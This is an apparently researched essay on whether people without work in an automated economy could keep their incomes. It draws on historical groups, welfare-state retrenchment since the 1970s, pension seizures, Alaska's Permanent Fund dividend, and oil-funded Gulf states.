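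In the 1870s, about 7,000 families owned most of the land in Britain and Ireland and dominated Parliament. Cheap American grain reduced farm rents, farm workers gained the vote, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 80% in 1949. As a class, these families lost nearly all their political power within a century, and many had to sell their land. But others bought shares, married heiresses or put their estates into trusts. The Grosvenors, whose fields became Mayfair and Belgravia, are still one of the richest families in Britain.

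A population living on capital would be most like the British aristocracy if people still controlled parliaments and courts. Its share of wealth might shrink, as Millidge expects, but gradually and under known rules. This is more comforting for the rich than for everyone else. A duke who lost 80% of a £50,000 income still had £10,000, at a time when a farm labourer earned less than £50. A household that needs 100 a year and gets 120 from its shares can lose only a sixth of its income before it can no longer meet its needs.

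If those who controlled the machines also made the law, the monks would be a better comparison, because they had a lot of property, no means of defending it and a ruler who wanted it.

People who depended on a promised income would be in much the same position as India's princes after independence. The princes had given up their states in return for yearly payments called privy purses, which the new constitution guaranteed. The payments took a tiny share of the national budget, but many voters saw them as an insult to equality. When Indira Gandhi's government tried to end them in 1970, the Supreme Court stopped it. She won a large majority the next year, and Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments, about two decades after they were first guaranteed.

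### Groups that live apart

The Amish, who came up in the debate over AI and property, are a poor example of people who contribute nothing. About 400,000 of them live in North America, most without cars or mains electricity. They farm, build houses, sell furniture, and pay income and property taxes. They also look after their own old people and mostly refuse public benefits, so they cost their neighbours very little.

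The government hasn't always left the Amish alone. In 1961 tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who had refused on religious grounds to pay Social Security tax. Many Americans were outraged, and in 1965 Congress created an exemption that covered the Amish. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The judgment described the community's members as "productive and very law-abiding", an argument that would not have been available to a group that produced nothing.

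Ultra-Orthodox men in Israel who study religious texts full time are a closer match. They live on stipends, donations and often their wives' wages. When Israel was founded, the government excused about 400 students from military service, too few to make much difference to the army. The ultra-Orthodox now make up more than an eighth of the population. Their parties have often held the balance of power, so governments have kept both the exemption and the funding, even though many other Israelis resent these policies. In June 2024, when the army was short of soldiers because of the war in Gaza, the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption had no legal basis and that the state couldn't fund seminaries for students who should be serving. For 75 years, votes had protected these men even though they produced little that others would pay for. That protection weakened once the exemption put a heavy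 burden on other Israelis.

### The four tests

The table applies the tests of usefulness, cost, patron and opinion to each group. Cost includes what others could gain by taking the group's property, because even a monastery that asked the Crown for nothing held land the Crown wanted. Few of these groups were ruined only because they stopped being useful. The worst losses came when someone powerful also wanted what the group had and nobody would enforce the group's claim to it.

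| | Usefulness | Cost | Patron | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish communities in Europe | Failed in many Protestant cities | Unclear | Failed under weak rulers | Often held after 1600, despite hostility |
| Muslims in former Indian ports | Mostly held for over 200 years | Unclear | Mostly held where politicians had little reason to help | Mostly held |
| Indigenous nations | Failed | Failed once settlers wanted the land | Failed when Britain withdrew | Failed narrowly in Congress |
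| English monasteries | Unclear | Failed | Failed | Support in the north didn't save them |
| French nobility | Privileges failed, most land held | Privileges failed | Failed with the monarchy | Privileges failed, most land held |
| British aristocracy | Power failed, much wealth held | Held for the richest | Untested | Power failed, much wealth held |
| Indian princes | Failed | Untested, since payments stayed small | Failed | Failed |
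| Amish | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested, since opinion stayed friendly |
| Full-time religious students in Israel | Held without economic usefulness | Weakening since 2024 | Untested while their parties stayed influential | Held for decades |

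## What welfare states have cut and kept since the 1970s

India's princes were a few hundred families, and many voters resented the government's payments to them. Pensions and benefits in rich democracies go to many millions of people, most of whom can vote. When growth slowed in the 1970s, governments had a strong reason to cut this support, and some came to power promising to do so.

Total spending didn't fall. In 17 rich countries, public social spending rose from 7.9% of GDP in 1960 to 17.9% in 2000, according to the OECD's *Social spending*. The average for all OECD members was 20% in 2019, rose to 23% in the first year of the pandemic and fell back to about 20.5% by 2022. Most of the growth came early, and Kenworthy notes in *The Good Society* that since the mid-1980s social programmes have changed a good deal but their overall size and generosity have grown little.

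### How programmes create their own defenders

*The New Politics of the Welfare State* (Pierson, 1996) gives the best-known explanation for this stability, which is that governments win votes by introducing a pension but lose them by cutting one. If a government took £1,000 a year from each of a million disabled people and shared the money among 33 million taxpayers, each taxpayer would gain about £30 a year and might never notice. Each claimant would remember the loss at the next election. People also react more strongly to losses than to gains.

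Large programmes also give people a reason to organise. By the late 1980s, AARP had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300. In many countries, almost half of voters received benefits or worked in education, health care or social services. The trade unions that had fought for the programmes grew weaker, but these people could still defend them.

Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain disliked much of the welfare state and faced few constitutional obstacles to cutting it, yet social spending came to about 26% of output in both 1979 and 1990. Her clearest success was selling about 1.5 million council homes to their tenants, which many of the people affected welcomed. In the United States, Ronald Reagan cut several programmes for the poor in his first year, but nobody in Congress would sponsor his plan to hand cash welfare and food stamps over to the states.

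Sweden faced much more financial pressure. Between 1989 and 1993, unemployment rose from 3% to over 12%, and the government went from the largest budget surplus in the OECD to the largest deficit. A centre-right coalition cut unemployment benefit from 90% to 80% of previous earnings and made people wait longer for sick pay, but it kept the main programmes. In 1994 voters returned the Social Democrats to power after they promised to reduce the deficit mainly by raising taxes.

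Pierson found a similar pattern in opinion polls, where support for welfare spending dipped when the economy did badly and recovered as soon as governments began to make serious cuts.

This is encouraging for people without work, because they could use all these defences without producing anything, as long as their votes count and they have some way to organise. But one obstacle to cuts would be weaker in an automated economy. Countries find it hard to abolish pensions that today's workers pay to today's pensioners, because workers would have to support their parents' generation while also saving for their own old age. Someone who owned many robots would not have this problem, since they would already have enough to live on.

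### Shrinking without a vote

A government can also let a benefit shrink by doing nothing. Hacker (2004) called this policy drift in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, and argued that researchers who looked only for votes to cut programmes had missed much of what happened to American social protection.

Inflation has eroded the main American cash benefit for poor families. The amount didn't rise automatically with prices, and most states failed to raise it. Its real value therefore fell faster under Jimmy Carter, when inflation was high, than under Reagan. In 1996 Congress replaced the programme with fixed grants to the states totalling about $16.5 billion a year. It never linked the grants to inflation, and they have since lost about half their value. The benefit reached 68 of every 100 poor families with children in 1996 and about 21 by 2020.

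Drift also happens when new risks appear and the rules don't change to cover them. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits with a little-noticed clause that exempted employers from state insurance rules if they paid for their workers' health care directly. Companies rushed to use the exemption, which made it harder for states to extend coverage to the growing number of people without insurance. To keep it, companies only had to stop Congress from changing the clause, which is much easier than passing a law. Hacker thinks some drift is accidental but much of it reflects deliberate efforts to block updates.

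Pierson was still right that open attacks on popular programmes usually fail, which helps to explain why opponents turned to quieter methods. But because they did, the lack of a vote to cut a benefit is weak evidence that it is safe. Hacker also points out that the defenders Pierson described were much stronger for some programmes than for others. American pensioners could fight cuts effectively, while parents on cash welfare were poor, scattered and unable to unite against them in 1996.

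A benefit that rises only with prices can fall behind earnings. Thatcher's government stopped raising the basic state pension in line with earnings, and the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings in 1979 to about a sixth by 2010. Later governments raised it faster again. The decline would be far larger in a fast-growing automated economy. If a basic income started at 40% of the average income and rose only with prices, 30 years of 10% annual real growth per person would reduce it to 2.3% of the average.

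### Who lost and who didn't

Total spending can hide large cuts because it depends on both the number of recipients and what each one gets. If unemployment doubles and the government cuts each person's benefit by a third, spending on those benefits still rises by a third. Mass automation could therefore push welfare budgets to record levels while each recipient gets less.

Allan and Scruggs (2004), in *Political Partisanship and Welfare State Reform in Advanced Industrial Societies*, used replacement rates instead. A replacement rate is the share of normal take-home pay that a worker keeps when she goes on benefits. They calculated it for the first six months of unemployment or sickness, averaging the rates for a single worker and a married worker with two children. The table shows their unemployment figures for eight of the 18 countries they studied.

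| | 1975 | Highest, 1975–99 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 62.5% | 62.5% | 32% |
| Ireland | 61.5% | 72% | 42.5% |
| Denmark | 69% | 84% | 63.5% |
| Sweden | 79% | 86.5% | 72.5% |
| United States | 63% | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| Germany | 69% | 69% | 65.5% |
| Norway | 54% | 71% | 70% |
| Italy | 13% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

By 1999 the rate was at least five points below its peak in 11 of the 18 countries. Britain had cut its rate to 35% by 1985, midway through the period when its social spending seemed stable. Pierson later conceded that he had underestimated the British cuts of the 1980s.

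*The end of welfare states as we know them?* (Sowula, Gehrig and colleagues, 2023) tracks welfare in Britain, Germany and Sweden into the late 2010s, using a generosity index that also counts how long benefits last and how many people qualify. Sweden's unemployment insurance became about 40% less generous between 1992 and 2019, which left it slightly less generous than Britain's had been in the early 1980s. In the slump of the 1990s, Sweden spent about 4.5% of GDP on unemployment benefits and job programmes. After the 2008 financial crisis it spent 1.6%, although unemployment was nearly as high.

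Germany looks stable on the same index, but it covers only the first six months of unemployment. In 2004, a single person who had earned average wages and been out of work for one to two years received 55% of those wages. A reform cut this to 27% in 2005, and by 2011 it was 17%. People who had been unemployed longest lost the most, and workers whose occupations disappear are likely to join them.

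Pensioners did better. Sweden and Germany both reduced the share of earnings that a standard pension replaces, though much of the German cut falls on future pensioners because the rate keeps declining until 2030. The British system became more generous after 2000. Pensioners also live longer. In Britain, someone who retired at 65 in 2018 could expect to draw a pension for 6 years longer than someone who retired in 1970. The increase was 6.4 years in Germany and 7.25 years in Sweden.

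This fits the public's ranking of who deserves help, with the old first and the unemployed near the bottom. But the old also have more votes, so either sympathy or voting power could explain why they did better. Sick pay helps to separate these explanations, because people sympathise with the sick, but the sick are too few, and the group's membership changes too much, for them to be a powerful lobby. Allan and Scruggs found that sick pay had fallen more than five points from its peak in 11 of 17 countries, about as many as for unemployment benefit. Sympathy alone apparently didn't protect it, although governments may have suspected that some claimants weren't ill.

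A strong welfare tradition did not prevent cuts either. Scruggs and Ramalho Tafoya (2022) report in *Fifty years of welfare state generosity* that several of the classic social democratic countries had the largest falls in generosity over three decades. Their benefits had been more generous to begin with, and Sweden's are still more generous overall than Britain's. But in 2019 relative poverty, the share of people who are poor compared with their country's typical income, was higher in Sweden, Germany and Britain than it had been in Britain in the early 1980s. Sweden's rate had at least doubled since then. Relative poverty can rise while the poor get richer, as happened in Sweden after 2005, when absolute poverty fell.

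### Did global competition force the cuts?

In 1978 the political scientist David Cameron found that, among rich countries, public sectors had grown most where trade was largest relative to the economy. This is almost the opposite of what we would expect if owners' ability to move capital to countries with lower taxes kept welfare states small in the countries that trade most. Twenty years later, the economist Dani Rodrik found a similar link between trade and the size of government in a sample of more than 100 countries. He argued that people whose jobs depend on foreign markets want government to protect them against bad years abroad.

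Torben Iversen and Thomas Cusack disputed this explanation in 2000, arguing that welfare states grew mainly because people were losing jobs in farming and industry, often to machines, and had skills that were worth little elsewhere. If they are right, governments have already responded to one long wave of automation by spending more on the people it hurt. Most of those people, or at least their children, found work in services and went on paying taxes.

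When Pierson reviewed the evidence, he also found little support for the idea that companies would leave countries with expensive welfare states, which Europeans call social dumping. Companies care about roads, skills and productivity as well as the cost of benefits. He added that countries can do worse economically than their neighbours for a very long time without copying them, and that politicians worry more about the next election than about growth in ten years.

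Unemployment benefits became more alike across countries between 1975 and 1999, partly because countries with less generous benefits, such as Italy and Austria, raised them. A race to the bottom would not produce such increases.

Competition has had a clearer effect on taxes. The average tax rate on company profits in OECD countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to less than 25% two decades later. Governments could still fund their welfare states because they collected most of their money from wages and spending, and few workers or shoppers move abroad to avoid tax. If most income went to the owners of machines, governments would have to rely much more on the kind of tax that competition has already pushed down. So the evidence that open economies can afford large welfare states may be a poor guide to an economy where wages are a small part of income.

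### When the money runs out

Greece's debt crisis began in 2009, and from 2010 the government depended on loans from other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund, which required it to cut spending. Over the next several years it cut pensions about a dozen times and abolished the extra payments pensioners used to get at Christmas, at Easter and in summer. By common estimates, the smallest pensions fell by about 15% and the largest by more than 40%. In 2015 the country's highest administrative court ruled that some of the cuts were unconstitutional, but pensioners recovered only 11 months' worth of the money.

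In January 2015 Greek voters replaced the parties that had made the cuts with a government that had promised to end austerity, but by August it had signed a new loan agreement that required more pension savings. Pensioners were still better off than many younger people. Unemployment reached about 27%, jobless benefits lasted a year at most, and in surveys around half of households said a pension was their main source of income.

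Detroit filed for bankruptcy in 2013 with debts of about $18 billion. Michigan's constitution protects public pensions, but a judge ruled that federal bankruptcy law allowed the city to cut them. Charitable foundations, the state and the city's art museum then promised about $800 million over 20 years, partly to stop creditors from forcing a sale of the museum's collection. Thanks to this money, most retired city workers lost only 4.5% of their monthly pensions, and retired police officers and firefighters lost none.

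Retirees lost more through less visible cuts. The city ended yearly pension increases for its general retirees and reduced them for police and firefighters. At 2% inflation, a pension that never rises loses a third of its purchasing power in 20 years, far more than the 4.5% cut that made headlines. The city also got rid of most of what it owed for retirees' health care.

In 1996 the Russian government was short of tax revenue and left many pensioners unpaid for months, although the law still entitled them to the money. Jensen and Richter (2004), in *The health implications of social security failure*, compared the same people before and during the crisis. Poverty doubled among the pensioners who went unpaid, and they ate less protein and fewer calories. The men among them were also more likely to die over the next two years.

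Households with unpaid pensioners received no more money from relatives elsewhere than before, probably because many of those relatives were also short of cash. They also didn't reduce the money they sent to relatives, so they bore the whole loss themselves. The government cleared most of the arrears in 1997, and after reforms in 2002 it generally paid pensions on time and in full. This came too late for some pensioners, because even a brief interruption can permanently harm someone who lives on a single payment.

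### When governments took private pension accounts

Owning assets may not make people much safer than depending on a yearly decision to pay them. From the 1980s, several countries moved part of their pension systems into individual accounts, where private managers invested each worker's compulsory contributions, but three governments later took back much of the money.

- **Argentina.** In 2008 Congress closed the private pension system and transferred about $30 billion to the state. More than nine million people had accounts.
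- **Hungary.** In 2010 the government told about three million savers that if they kept their private accounts, they would stop earning a state pension. Some 97% gave up their accounts, which together were worth about 10% of GDP.
- **Poland.** In 2014 the government took slightly more than half of the assets in private pension funds, mostly its own bonds, and cancelled the bonds. This reduced the public debt by around 9% of GDP.

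In all three countries, savers got a promise of a larger state pension in place of what they had owned. The promise may turn out to be worth as much as the account, but a later government can lower the pension by changing a formula, so savers lost the protection the accounts were meant to give them.

Property owners did not generally panic. None of the three governments took shares or savings that people had acquired by choice, and Poland's constitutional court accepted the argument that compulsory pension contributions were public money, so other owners could reasonably conclude that their property was different. The accounts were also easy to take because a few regulated companies held all the money.

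Universal basic capital, in which every citizen receives income-producing assets, would have some of the same weaknesses if the state created the accounts and could describe their contents as public money. The assets would be harder to take if people held them directly and mixed them with assets they had bought themselves. But owners can also spend their assets. During the pandemic, Chile's Congress allowed people to withdraw part of their pension savings three times. The withdrawals were very popular, and people took out about $50 billion and emptied many accounts.

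### Cuts and retreats since 2025

In July 2025 the United States passed a tax and spending law that made large cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The law requires many working-age adults to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month to keep their coverage, with exemptions for parents of younger children and people in poor health. States have until January 2027 to apply this rule. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the rule would leave about 5 million more people uninsured by 2034.

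Arkansas introduced a similar work requirement for Medicaid in 2018. About 18,000 people lost their coverage within months, and a judge blocked it the following year. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues found no increase in employment. They estimated that more than 95% of the people affected already met the requirement or should have been exempt, but many hadn't heard of it or were confused about how to report their hours.

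The 2025 law also extended the work requirement for food aid to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is at least 14. Those rules took effect first, and the Budget Office expected them to cut the number of recipients by about 2.4 million in an average month. The law left Social Security pensions unchanged and gave many people over 65 a new tax deduction.

A work requirement would be especially harmful if automation removed the jobs, because people would lose their health care for not doing work they couldn't find. Study and volunteering would still count toward the requirement, but Arkansas's experience suggests that many would lose coverage because of paperwork.

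In March 2025, Britain's Labour government proposed making it harder to qualify for Personal Independence Payment, which helps disabled people with extra living costs whether or not they work. The proposal was part of a package meant to save about £5 billion a year, which the government itself estimated would push 250,000 people into relative poverty. More than 120 Labour MPs backed a move to block the bill, and on the day of the main vote ministers dropped the changes to the disability payment, promising a review before any changes.

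Another cut survived. Since April 2026, most people who newly claim the health-related part of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, have received about £50 a week, roughly half what most existing claimants get. The government had found it much easier to cut payments for future claimants, most of whom didn't know they would ever need the benefit.

Governments have retreated on pensions too. Britain withdrew a winter heating payment from about 10 million pensioners in 2024 and gave it back to most of them the next year. France raised its retirement age from 62 to 64 in 2023 despite large protests, but in December 2025 parliament suspended the change until after the next presidential election. The same month, Germany's parliament guaranteed the current pension level until 2031, although younger members of the governing party objected to the cost. Denmark voted in 2025 to raise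 its pension age to 70, but only from 2040 and for people born after 1970.

These disputes are likely to continue. Global Government Forum's *Government efforts to ‘restore’ public finances are falling short, OECD warns* reports that health care and pensions are among the areas where governments most often look for savings. Yet spending in the average OECD country is due to rise by 0.8% of GDP between 2024 and 2026. In an OECD survey, 72% of people said their government should do more for their economic and social security, and only 5% wanted it to do less.

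Like Britain's future claimants, people who will lose their jobs to machines in ten years don't yet think of themselves as a group, and no organisation represents them. If governments expect mass unemployment, they can reduce its cost most easily before it arrives, by changing the benefit rules for people who still have jobs.

### Do people claim more freely over time?

Welfare states may fare worse over the next fifty years than over the past fifty if long experience of generous benefits weakens the norms that support them, as the model by Lindbeck and colleagues suggests it could. In 2010, Martin Halla, Mario Lackner and Friedrich Schneider tested part of this idea using answers from people in many countries to a World Values Survey question on whether it is ever justifiable to claim government benefits to which they aren't entitled. They found that higher social spending had little immediate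 effect on disapproval of such claims, or even strengthened it slightly, but was associated with weaker disapproval over the longer run.

The survey recorded what people said, and they may only have become more honest about views they already held. Countries with growing welfare states were also changing in other ways, such as becoming less religious, and the study can't fully separate these influences.

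Martin Ljunge (2012) looked at behaviour instead, and found in Swedish records that younger generations took sick leave considerably more often than older generations had at the same age. Worse health didn't seem to explain the difference, and he interpreted it as people gradually adapting to the welfare state. But younger generations also reached each age in later years, when work may have become more stressful or doctors more willing to sign people off. A study has to make assumptions to separate the effects of such changes from the effect of belonging to a later generation.

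Both studies are about people's willingness to claim benefits. People without work depend more on others' willingness to pay for those benefits, and the two can change independently. In Sweden, support for most of the major social programmes was higher in 1992 than in 1986, according to polls Pierson cites, even though younger Swedes had been claiming more sick pay. More claims could still turn the people who pay against those who claim, and Sweden did make sick pay less generous in the 1990s.

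### Voters who worked

In each of these countries, most voters worked, had worked or expected to work, so they had a selfish reason to keep paying, as Rangel's model describes. Even unemployment benefit was insurance for people with jobs. No rich democracy has had to support a majority who had never worked and never would.

People disabled since childhood come closest to the position of people who no longer produce anything, and rich countries have supported them for decades. But they are few, so supporting them takes a small share of output, and any parent might have a disabled child.

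Governments also needed the tax revenue that workers provided. Taxes on labour bring in about half of all tax revenue in the European Union, so even finance ministers with little concern for workers' welfare had some reason to fund health care, schools and retraining.

Greece may be the best guide to what happens when the people with the money aren't accountable to the people who need it. Greek pensioners could vote out their own government, but not the foreign lenders who set the terms of its loans. The lenders kept providing money, partly because they feared a Greek collapse would damage their own banks and currency. Owners of machines might have less to fear from the ruin of people who had never worked for them, bought from them or owed them anything.

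## Places that pay citizens who need not work

Some governments get much of their money from natural resources such as oil, so they depend far less on taxing their citizens' work than Greece or Sweden does. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Several of them share the income with their citizens as cash, cheap fuel or well-paid government jobs.

These places are the closest existing match for an economy run by machines, but they all still depend on human workers. An oil field needs few, but hospitals, shops and building sites need many, whether citizens or migrants.

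### Alaska's fund and its dividend

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to create the Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals goes into the fund's principal, which the state may invest but not spend. The amendment's backers wanted to save for the future and to stop politicians from wasting the oil money. By June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, including $59.4 billion in principal, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (2026). The whole fund comes to about $147,000 for each Alaskan who gets a dividend.

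The state has paid residents a dividend from the fund's income every year since 1982. Under the formula set by law, residents who qualify equally share half of 21% of the fund's income over the past five years. If the fund earned $22.5 billion in five years and 630,000 people qualified, each would get about $3,750.

Alaska followed its dividend formula for more than three decades. In May 2016, the legislature followed it again and voted $1.362 billion for dividends, even though low oil prices had left a large budget deficit. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money. The legislature didn't try to override him, which would have taken three-quarters of its members, and each resident got $1,022. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the veto the hardest decision he had made as governor but said it was necessary to secure future dividends.

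Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued the state. The 1976 amendment says that the fund's income goes into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". The three argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the money should reach residents automatically, without a yearly vote or the risk of a veto. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) because an older clause forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose. The judges held that the 1976 amendment made an exception to that clause for money going into the fund but not for money coming out of it. They stressed that their decision did not depend on whether the dividend was good policy.

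The dividend had therefore always depended on a yearly decision, but few Alaskans had reason to notice while the legislature kept making the same decision. After the ruling, both the governor and the legislature could ignore the formula, as one critic complained in the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*.

The table compares the payments with estimates of what the formula would have given in six of the years. Most of the payment figures come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The payments for 2022, 2024 and 2026 include some energy relief.

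| Year | Paid | Formula (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | $2,100 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | $2,350 |
| 2018 | $1,600 | – |
| 2019 | $1,606 | – |
| 2020 | $992 | – |
| 2021 | $1,114 | – |
| 2022 | $3,284 | – |
| 2023 | $1,312 | $3,900 |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $3,640 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $3,800 |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $3,650–3,800 |

The estimate for 2017 comes from Alaska Public Media (2017), and those for 2023, 2025 and 2026 come from the governor's budget proposals. Keithley, who campaigns against the cuts, projected the 2024 figure in *Brad Keithley’s Chart of the Week*. He also calculated that the state withheld more than it paid in five of the eight years to 2023.

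### A protected asset and a tolerated payment

The fund's income now pays for 50 to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year, the Juneau Empire reports, so the dividend competes with schools and roads for money. In 2026 the governor asked for $2.37 billion to pay the full formula amount. The House voted for about $1,500 per person, the Senate reduced this to $1,000, and the final cost was $674 million, according to the Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026). The other $200 in the table was energy relief.

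Legislators had a reasonable case for refusing the governor. By the figures in *A Frank Budget Conversation* (Painter, 2026), the full dividend would have left a deficit of $1.54 billion and cut the state's main budget reserve to $1.6 billion. A second year like that would have nearly emptied it. Alaska could also have raised taxes, since it has neither a state income tax nor a statewide sales tax. Cutting everyone's dividend by $2,450 costs a family of four $9,800, about a quarter of a $40,000 income but only 2.5% of a $400,000 one.

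The principal did much better. In the same budget, lawmakers moved $1.49 billion of earnings into it to make up for inflation, more than twice what they spent on dividends. They can't take the principal without amending the constitution, which requires two-thirds of both houses and a majority of voters. But the constitution protects only the number of dollars in the principal, not what they can buy, and lawmakers are also free to skip the yearly top-up for inflation.

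Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but the state doesn't have to pay residents a dividend. Alaskans own the fund only as a group, so none of them can sell a share, take it to another state or sue for the income. A national fund of robots could have the same flaw, and could grow for a century under constitutional protection while paying less and less to the people it was meant to support.

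Voters have given the dividend some protection. No legislature has abolished it, and since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years, according to the Juneau Empire. But the 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, although prices had more than tripled. The Juneau Independent notes that it was the lowest ever after inflation.

### Iran's cash and its inflation

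Iran's government used to keep fuel and bread very cheap. In December 2010 it raised their prices steeply and began to pay nearly every citizen 455,000 rials a month in compensation. The payments initially came to about 29% of the median household's income, making them among the largest any country has made to almost its whole population. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei later found no sign that the payments made people work less overall.

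The payment was fixed in rials. Sanctions and money creation soon drove inflation above 30%, and the payment had lost more than half of its purchasing power by 2014 and more than four-fifths by the end of the decade. In 2022 the government introduced larger payments for all but the richest households to compensate for ending another subsidy.

A fixed payment loses half its value in 35 years at 2% inflation and in about three years at 25%. Politicians who want to save money can simply leave the payment unchanged while inflation reduces its value, as American states did with cash welfare.

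### What to link a payment to

The usual remedy is indexation, raising a payment automatically in line with something else. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) concludes that a basic income fixed in money would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, and considers linking it to total output or to the income from capital.

The choice of which income to base payments on matters more as income shifts from wages to chips and robots. Suppose a government pays citizens an amount equal to 20% of all wages, and wages fall from 60% of output to 5%. The payments shrink from 12% of output to 1%. If the government instead pays out 20% of the income from chips and robots, and that income rises from 30% of output to 90%, the payments grow from 6% of output to 18%.

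Growiec and colleagues expect revenue from a tax on the use of AI software to fade. In their model, software needs chips and robots to do anything useful. Since software is easy to copy and hardware isn't, hardware becomes the bottleneck and its owners end up with almost all the income. Wossnig's simulation supported a levy on AI revenue because it assumed that AI models would stay hard to copy. Nobody knows which assumption is right, so it would be risky to tie a payment to only one of them.

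Owners would also have reason to oppose indexing payments to their own income. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than the economy, and see an advantage in universal basic capital because people's assets would grow with the capital stock without an index. This holds only if people's holdings include new companies as well as old ones. Otherwise, citizens would lose ground in the way Millidge describes.

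Alaska's experience is a reason not to rely too much on indexation. State law still contains a formula that ties the dividend to the fund's income, but legislators have ignored it for a decade.

### Citizens and guests in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies share their oil income partly through jobs. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60% of working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%, according to a survey cited in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026). These jobs were secure, with higher pay and lighter workloads than private firms offered. Many young people preferred to wait for one rather than take private work. Citizens also got free health care and schooling, help with housing, and cheap petrol, water and electricity, and they paid no income tax.

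After oil prices collapsed in 2014, Saudi Arabia raised the price of fuel, water and electricity. In September 2016 it also cut the allowances that made up a good part of many state employees' pay, but the king restored them seven months later after widespread complaints. The government introduced a 5% sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020. Kuwait's elected parliament approved higher electricity prices in 2016 but exempted citizens' homes.

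Even rulers who face no elections apparently worry about angering citizens, but they can respond to anger with repression. Chan and colleagues report that when Gulf governments cut subsidies and people objected, the authorities often restricted civic life and increased repression. Gulf rulers have thus used both of the options that Acemoglu and colleagues modelled, redistribution and repression.

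Foreigners did much worse. They make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the Emirates and about four in ten in Saudi Arabia, and they do most of the private-sector work. Under the sponsorship system, *kafala*, a worker's right to stay depends on an employer. Governments have loosened the rules in recent years, but a foreigner who loses a job usually still has to find another quickly or leave, even after 30 years in the country. In 2017 Saudi Arabia began charging foreign workers a monthly fee for each family member living with them, and began paying cash to citizens on low and middle incomes to offset higher prices.

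A Bangladeshi builder who does useful work every day has almost no claim on the state, while a citizen with little to do has a large one. Support depends on membership and hardly at all on usefulness. This is encouraging for people without work, if they count as members.

A state can change who qualifies, though. When it shares out a fixed income, each member gets more if there are fewer members. If only a tenth of residents qualify, each gets ten times what they would get if all residents shared equally. Since 2024 Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and with it their claim to benefits. Many of them were women who had become Kuwaiti by marrying Kuwaiti men. The government says it is correcting fraud and improper naturalisations, and saving money may not be its main motive.

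Alaska tried a milder version in 1980, when its first dividend plan would have paid residents more for each year they had lived in the state. The United States Supreme Court struck the plan down in 1982 because it denied newcomers equal treatment. The newcomers could appeal, as American citizens, to a court outside Alaska, but a builder in Doha has no comparable protection. People who no longer produce anything would also be safer if those who paid them could not redefine who belongs.

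### Does oil weaken democracy?

The core of the intelligence curse argument is that if a government funded by oil can ignore its citizens, one funded by machines might do the same. The political scientist Michael Ross tested the claim about oil in 2001 with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for more repression, and that it lets a country grow rich without the education and industrial jobs that help people organise.

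Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that comparing oil-rich countries with others proves little about oil's effect on democracy, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Using data for 168 countries from as early as 1800, they tracked how democratic each country was as its resource income rose and fell. They also checked whether oil producers had become less democratic than similar countries without oil. They found no long-run harm to democracy, and a small benefit in some tests.

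Ross returned to the question with Jørgen Juel Andersen in 2014, using Haber and Menaldo's data. They argued that oil began to matter only in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, so rulers had less to spend. They found that from about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil were less likely to become democratic. This seems a plausible way to reconcile the results, although it rests on a much shorter period.

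The evidence that oil keeps dictators in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found oil in 1969, and it is still one. Its sovereign wealth fund, a pool of state-owned investments, is worth around $2 trillion. Trammell and Ho point out that the fund helps pay for public services, whereas Alaska's pays dividends. Norway's constitution doesn't protect the fund. Governments follow a guideline to spend no more than its expected yearly return, now estimated at 3%, but parliament could drop the guideline by a simple majority. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while producing a great deal of oil, but Hugo Chávez and his successor then dismantled its democracy.

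Norway is a reassuring example of what good institutions can do with unearned money, but its government still needs its citizens, because most adults work and pay substantial taxes. Its experience therefore doesn't answer the main question of whether people would stay secure if their government no longer needed them.

### Living on income that someone else controls

Marriages offer some evidence about dependence on a smaller scale. Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed research on several groups of people who don't work or don't need to. In one study, women with money of their own were more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave happy ones. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average, compared with 21% for men, largely because many of the women had given up years of paid work to raise children.

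A divorced wife can ask a court to divide the couple's property, but a population living on payments from machine owners might have no such court, and it couldn't move to another economy.

People who depend on others for their income can be happy. Over 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives, and Gulf citizens in government jobs report being happier than those in private ones. Choice seems to matter a lot. The 20 to 30% of retirees who felt forced out of work have worse physical and mental health than those who left willingly, even after researchers allow for income and earlier health. Status matters too. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied when they reached retirement age, though their income and daily routine had barely changed. None of these findings show that the incomes of people in these groups are secure.

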